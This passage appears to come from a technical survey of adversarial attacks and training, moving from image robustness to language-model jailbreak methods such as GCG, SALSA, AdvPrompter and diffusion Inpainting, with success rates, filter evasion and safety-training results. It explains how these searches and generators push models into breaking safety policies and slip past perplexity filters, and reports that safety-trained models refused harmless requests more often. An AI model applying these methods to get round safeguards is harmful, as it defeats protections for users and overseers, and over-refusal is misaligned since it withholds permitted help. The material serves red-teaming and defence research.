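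A random start makes this harder and adds almost no computation. Suppose the start is equally likely to be anywhere between $-0.25$ and 0.25, and the attack then takes one step of 0.25 in the direction of the gradient, with clipping. Three quarters of the examples lie inside the budget instead of at its edge, and many of them are near the peak, so training has to lower the loss there too.

Random starts don't always prevent single-step training from failing suddenly after many good epochs. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. A trainer who measures only FGSM accuracy will miss it, so it's worth running PGD on a small set of images after every epoch. The trainer can then stop early and keep the parameters from before the collapse. Dong and colleagues therefore limit their warning about FGSM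 training to versions without random starts or early stopping.

Very high accuracy on clean images can be another warning sign. The FGSM-trained classifier reached 93.80% and the one trained on an image-only generator reached 94.53%, both close to the accuracy from ordinary training, but both had almost no accuracy under PGD. The PGD-trained classifiers reached about 87% on clean images.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

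All these comparisons use the same kind of perturbation in training and testing. Dong and colleagues state that they study unseen attacks within one perturbation budget, not robustness to other kinds of change.

Robustness in L∞ and L2 can require different classifiers. Suppose one classifier relies on a single pixel whose value is 0.5 from the decision boundary. An attacker needs a change of 0.5 to fool it, in either norm. Another classifier adds up 100 pixels, and an attacker can fool it by changing each one by 0.2. That change is only 0.2 in L∞ but $0.2\times\sqrt{100}=2$ in L2. L∞ training would therefore favour the first classifier, while L2 training would favour the second.

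On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values, a classifier that is completely robust to L∞ changes of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to be robust only to L2 changes of up to 0.031, because an attacker could concentrate the L2 change in one value. Conversely, a classifier that is completely robust to L2 changes of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to be robust only to L∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255. A trained classifier may withstand larger changes than these guarantees cover, but this has to be tested.

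The gap is much larger for unrestricted examples. Images that Song and colleagues generated from scratch succeeded in 85.2% of targeted attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack almost completely defeated an adversarially trained classifier behind a diffusion purifier.

Training on unrestricted examples doesn't guarantee robustness to small perturbations either. A generator that changes backgrounds or object shapes may never produce the fine patterns that PGD finds, so the classifier would not learn to resist them. The generator can also teach the classifier wrong labels if its images no longer show the intended object. A trainer who needs both kinds of robustness has to include both kinds of example and test against each.

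### Extra clean images from diffusion models

A more established use of diffusion models in adversarial training is to supply extra clean images. The trainer generates labelled images, adds them to the real training set for variety, and perturbs both the real and generated images with PGD, a per-input search. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, by contrast, the model learns to generate images that are already adversarial.

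Extra images help because adversarial training easily overfits. The improved PGD baseline that Dong and colleagues tested relied partly on early stopping, which suggests that training for longer on the same images made the classifier less robust to attacks on new ones. They also list more data among the main improvements to PGD training. Generating images with a diffusion model is slow, but the trainer can do it once, before training, and attack the same images again in every epoch.

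The generated images must still match their labels. But the trainer, unlike an attacker, does not search for images that the classifier gets wrong, so mismatches are no more common than in the diffusion model's ordinary output. If the model generates the wrong object 2% of the time, about 2% of the extra labels will be wrong.

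## What changes when the input is text?

A language model processes text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only keep a token or swap it for another, so PGD's small gradient steps can't be applied to tokens.

The loss still has a gradient, because the model turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers. But almost none of the possible lists correspond to a token. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.8, 0.5). A small step from "good" might lead to (0.95, 0.25), where the nearest token is still "good", so converting it back to text undoes the step. If the step is long enough to reach "fine", the gradient may no longer give an accurate estimate of how the loss changes, just as a single FGSM step can overshoot on a curved loss.

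Text has no obvious perturbation budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a film review, while a complete rewrite may preserve it.

Much of the recent work on text tests whether a language model follows its safety policy, the rules about which requests it should refuse. The wrong answer here is a harmful response to a request that a person would still recognise as one to refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that this changes what robustness means. An image classifier should keep its label after a small change, whereas a safe language model should give no harmful response to any prompt. These attacks are therefore closer to unrestricted adversarial examples than to perturbations with a budget.

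### Greedy search over tokens

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search for text. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and changes the string to lower a loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin its response by complying. In outline, each step goes as follows:

1. The gradient gives an estimate, for every position in the string, of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
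2. The search picks some of the most promising replacements and runs the model on each to find the true loss.
3. It keeps the best string and starts again from there.

A string of ten tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has 300,000 possible single replacements, and the gradient ranks them all in one backward pass. The search needs its second stage because this ranking is only an estimate. For example, a replacement predicted to lower the loss by 0.8 may actually raise it by 0.1, while one predicted to lower it by 0.5 may lower it by 0.3.

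GCG is per-input optimisation when the attacker runs it for a single request. Running it on many requests together gives one string for all of them, the text equivalent of a universal perturbation.

Like PGD, GCG can miss solutions that exist. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei et al., 2026) reports that running several short searches, with extra steps for the most promising, finds better strings in less time than one long search. Surviving a single GCG run is therefore not strong evidence that a model is robust.

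### Learning from strings that a search has found

GCG returns one string, but many of the others it tries during its search also work. *AmpleGCG* (2024) uses them to train a generator, a language model that takes a request and generates strings for it. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which improves this generator, notes that strings can succeed even when their loss is relatively high, so keeping only the lowest-loss string discards useful examples. The generator's output is gibberish, like the strings it was trained on.

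*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) generates strings without using the request as input. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each example string into a short code and learns to reconstruct the string from it. After training, the attacker decodes random codes into new strings and tries them on any request. Like NAG, the image generator that turns random codes into universal perturbations, SALSA starts from random codes, but it learns only from examples rather than from a classifier's loss.

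Those examples came from per-input optimisation. SALSA's training set has 1,686 strings that GCG produced against three small language models, 1,274 of them against just one model.

### A bound on SALSA's success

Rajput and Subramanyam give a short argument for why imitation should work. Let $J(s)$ be the share of requests on which the string $s$ makes the target model break its safety policy. If an attacker draws strings from a distribution $r$, the expected success of a single try is

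$$\operatorname{Succ}(r)=\sum_s r(s)\,J(s)$$

Let $p$ be the distribution of the training strings and $p_\theta$ the distribution of the generator's strings. The bound is

$$\big|\operatorname{Succ}(p_\theta)-\operatorname{Succ}(p)\big|\ \le\ \operatorname{TV}(p_\theta,p)=\tfrac12\sum_s\big|p_\theta(s)-p(s)\big|$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no string in common.

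This follows because the difference in success is $\sum_s (p_\theta(s)-p(s))\,J(s)$. Since $J$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $J$ is 1 wherever $p_\theta$ exceeds $p$ and 0 elsewhere, which makes it equal to the total excess of $p_\theta$ over $p$. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit in the other direction.

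For example, suppose three strings work on 90%, 50% and 10% of requests. If the training set contains them in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected success is 62%. A generator that produces them in the proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an expected success of 54%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1, and the expected success falls by 0.08.

The bound does not guarantee success against a new target model, because $J$ depends on the target. The inequality still holds with the new $J$, but the training strings may all fail against the new target, and then even a perfect imitation of them would fail too.

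The bound is also of little use for a generator that produces new strings. The distribution $p$ gives every string outside the training set a probability of zero, so if 90% of the generator's output is new, the distance is at least 0.9. Rajput and Subramanyam credit SALSA with finding effective strings outside its training set, but the more of these it produces, the weaker their bound becomes.

### Success in any of many tries

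The bound concerns a single try, whereas SALSA's main results count a request as a success if any of 100 strings works. Many weak tries can add up to a high success rate. If each try independently succeeds with probability 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

SALSA's own results on Llama-2-13b-chat, an open language model, start from the same 5%:

| Strings tried per request | Measured success | With an independent 5% chance per try |
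|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rate is lower than predicted at 50 tries, probably because some requests are harder than others. If half the requests had a 9% chance per try and half had a 1% chance, the average would still be 5%, but only about 69% of requests would succeed within 50 tries. The starting figure is also rough, since five successes in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

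On the same model, GCG succeeded on 22% of requests, apparently with one string for each, so it is much more likely to succeed per try. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would also succeed about 92% of the time, but by SALSA's timings, ten GCG searches would take about an hour.

More tries also produce more false positives. Another language model usually judges whether each response is harmful. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 100 independent harmless responses 63% of the time. Running the same number of tries with random strings would show how much of a success rate comes from such errors.

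### SALSA's speed and targets

SALSA reports cutting generation time from 3.46 to 0.04 seconds per prompt. The abstract gives these figures after mentioning optimisation attacks, but the introduction shows that the comparison is with AmpleGCG-Plus, the strongest generative baseline. GCG, an optimisation attack, took 367 seconds. These timings exclude the target model's work. An evaluator who tries 100 strings on each of 100 requests needs 10,000 responses from the target model, and compared with that work, the difference between 3.46 and 0.04 seconds hardly matters.

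Most of SALSA's targets (Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o) date from 2024 or earlier. Rajput and Subramanyam also tested three newer open models, and the attack succeeded on every request with each. But they acknowledge that a 100% success rate can't show how strong the attack is or distinguish it from a weaker one.

GPT-4o is more informative because it resisted more often:

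| Source of the 100 strings per request | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus, usual training strings | 1% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, strings from more models | 22% |
| SALSA's training strings, drawn at random | 32% |
| SALSA | 45% |

Reusing SALSA's training strings beat both versions of AmpleGCG-Plus, so much of SALSA's lead comes from its data. The remaining gain of 13 points is some evidence that the generator helps, but not strong evidence. With only 100 requests, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 24% to 42% for the training strings and from 36% to 55% for SALSA.

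### Training a model to write prompts

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) train a language model to add readable text to a request. They describe this as amortised optimisation, so it is the closest text counterpart to AdvGAN. But AdvGAN's generator learns from the target model's gradient, and no useful gradient passes through a text generator's choice of a token.

AdvPrompter's training gets around this by alternating between search and imitation. For each request, the search builds a piece of text one token at a time. It considers continuations to which the generator assigns high probability, and favours those that make the target more likely to comply. The generator then trains on the results, and as it improves, it supplies better continuations for the next round of searching. The search uses the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. Paulus and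 colleagues conclude that gradients aren't crucial for finding such text, particularly when the text must be readable, because a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole token.

Training AdvPrompter against a target with seven billion parameters took about 16 hours on two GPUs. It then generated each prompt in one or two seconds, while the per-input searches took over 20 minutes each. On equal hardware, fewer than 50 searches would take as long as the training, so a generator makes up its training time after far fewer inputs here than it does when the alternative is a short gradient attack on images.

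The generator was considerably weaker per try, as the amortisation gap would suggest. These are the success rates on the requests used in training. AutoDAN is a per-input search that, unlike GCG, looks for readable text:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, one try | Vicuna-7B, ten tries | Llama-2-7B, one try | Llama-2-7B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, optimised for each request | 99.1% | not reported | 23.7% | not reported |
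| AutoDAN, optimised for each request | 92.7% | not reported | 20.9% | not reported |
| AdvPrompter | 56.7% | 93.3% | 8.0% | 17.6% |

On new requests, AdvPrompter's success rate with one try fell to 33.4% for Vicuna and 1.0% for Llama-2. With ten tries, it was 87.5% and 7.7%. Much of the success again came from the extra tries. Even an untrained version of the generator succeeded more often with more tries.

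Paulus and colleagues counted successes by searching responses for refusal phrases, which can count a harmless answer as a success. Under a stricter judge, AdvPrompter's success rates on new requests for Vicuna fell to 22.7% and 72.8%. Most of the other attacks' rates also fell, and the ranking with ten tries stayed the same.

### Sampling from a diffusion language model

An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens and fills in the whole sequence over many steps, so it learns which prompts and responses tend to occur together. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduces Inpainting, which keeps a harmful response fixed and uses the diffusion model to fill in a prompt that could have led to it.

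The attacker trains nothing and needs no access to the target. Unlike DiffAttack, Inpainting optimises nothing for the individual input and only draws samples.

Inpainting did especially well against models with additional safety training:

| Target model | GCG | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 100% |
| The same, with latent adversarial training | 20% | 98% |
| The same, with circuit breakers | 8% | 100% |
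| The same, with MixAT | 1% | 88% |
| ChatGPT-5, 100 tries for each attack | 4% | 53% |

On the open models, Inpainting drew 2,000 samples for each request. If all requests were equally hard, an 88% success rate would require only about a 0.1% chance of success per sample. However, GCG ran directly against each open model, using gradients that Inpainting did not have. The ChatGPT-5 comparison is fairer because both attacks had 100 tries and neither was fitted to the target, although ChatGPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting.

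Inpainting also used far less computation by the paper's estimate, which excludes the computation needed to run the target model on the samples. Pretraining the diffusion model took a lot of computation too, but someone else had already done it.

### Diversity, transfer and readability

Hu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each attack's prompts are, using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. Prompts from the diffusion model had an average similarity of 0.178, the lowest of the attacks compared, which included GCG. This is better evidence of variety than looking at samples, but similarity in meaning is a poor measure of how varied meaningless strings are. The evidence for SALSA is indirect, in that its success rises steeply with the number of strings, which would be unlikely if the generator produced only a few different ones.

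Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit one model's quirks from prompts that naturally go with a harmful response in ordinary text. Different models learn from much of the same text, so prompts of the second kind should transfer to many of them. Hu and colleagues tested prompts made for Llama 3 8B on five other models, and the diffusion model's prompts transferred far better than GCG's.

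*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* turns this into two assumptions, that the diffusion model is close to a common distribution of text and that the target is close to it too. Safety training deliberately moves the target away from that distribution, so the assumptions explain why transfer can happen but don't guarantee it for a particular model. In a test of three diffusion models, those trained on more text succeeded more often against the hardest targets, as the assumptions predict.

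GCG strings transfer much better to some models than to others. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, strings optimised on one source model succeeded on 79% of requests against Mistral-7B but on 6% against Gemma-7B.

Readability doesn't depend on whether the attacker uses a generator. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns each token a high probability. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/12, the perplexity is 12. In the tests on Vicuna-7B, text from AdvPrompter, a generator, had a perplexity of 12. GCG and AutoDAN both optimise each prompt separately, but GCG's text had a perplexity of about 92,000 and AutoDAN's had 83. AmpleGCG is also a generator, but it produces gibberish.

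### Filters

A developer can refuse prompts whose perplexity is too high. According to Paulus and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that such a filter easily stops GCG. *AutoDAN* (2023) reports that a perplexity filter blocked every GCG prompt in a transfer test and let every AutoDAN prompt through.

Later studies find the same weakness. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that low-perplexity strings get past filters tuned to catch GCG, but that low perplexity does not help against defences that judge meaning. Inpainting's prompts have about the same perplexity as ordinary ones, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many ordinary prompts.

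A perplexity filter that catches gibberish can also flag harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and can cause false alarms. It also describes computing perplexity in short windows, so that the average over a long e-mail doesn't hide a strange passage. This adds little computation, since a language model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway. In tests on models that read both images and text, *GhostPrompt* (2026) found that a perplexity filter flagged almost all prompts with optimised strings, but also an unacceptable number of harmless ones.

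A perplexity filter is therefore a reasonable way to detect meaningless strings but a poor way to detect adversarial prompts in general. An evaluator who tests it only against GCG would greatly overestimate how well it works.

### Safety training on each kind of example

Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to write 2,000 prompts and trained two target models to refuse them. On new requests, AdvPrompter's success rate with one try fell from 43.3% to 0.9% against Vicuna-7B and from 58.7% to 0% against Mistral-7B. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

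These figures come from the old generator. When Paulus and colleagues retrained AdvPrompter against the defended models, it succeeded about a third as often as it had before the safety training. The safety training still helped, but much less than the first test suggested, which shows why a defence needs an adaptive evaluation.

Small gradient steps become possible again in safety training. A trainer has access to the model's embeddings and can perturb them directly, because nobody has to turn the result back into text. Hu and colleagues combine this with prompts from a diffusion language model. They argue that the perturbations find the worst case near each training prompt, while the generated prompts cover kinds of request that the training set lacks. They tested the two ingredients separately on Llama 3 8B:

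| Examples used in safety training | GCG | Random character changes | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Embedding perturbations and GCG strings (MixAT) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with embedding perturbations | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

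Training on each kind of example protected mainly against similar attacks. Training on perturbations stopped GCG but not natural prompts, and training on natural prompts left the model open to random character changes. Training on both was slightly less effective against GCG and Inpainting but made the model by far the most robust overall. On Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, at least one attack worked on 18% of requests after the combined training, compared with 75% after MixAT.

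The quality of the generated prompts mattered as well as their number. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on the 16 most effective diffusion prompts for each harmful behaviour instead of a single effective one, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts, the success rate was 61%, higher than with the single effective prompt.

Hu and colleagues support their method with a bound much like SALSA's. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, replacing real prompts with generated ones changes the expected loss by at most $2M$ times the average total variation distance between their distributions. This bound has the same practical weakness as SALSA's, since nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts well enough to measure that distance.

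The safety training also made the models less helpful. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46 with the combined training, the same as with embedding perturbations alone. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46 with the combined training, but only to 0.54 with perturbations alone, so the extra robustness made that model even less helpful.

The Inpainting results may also somewhat overstate how robust the defended model is, because the training prompts came from the same sampling method as the attack. Inpainting doesn't adapt to its target, so a generator trained against the defended model, as in the second AdvPrompter test, might succeed more often.
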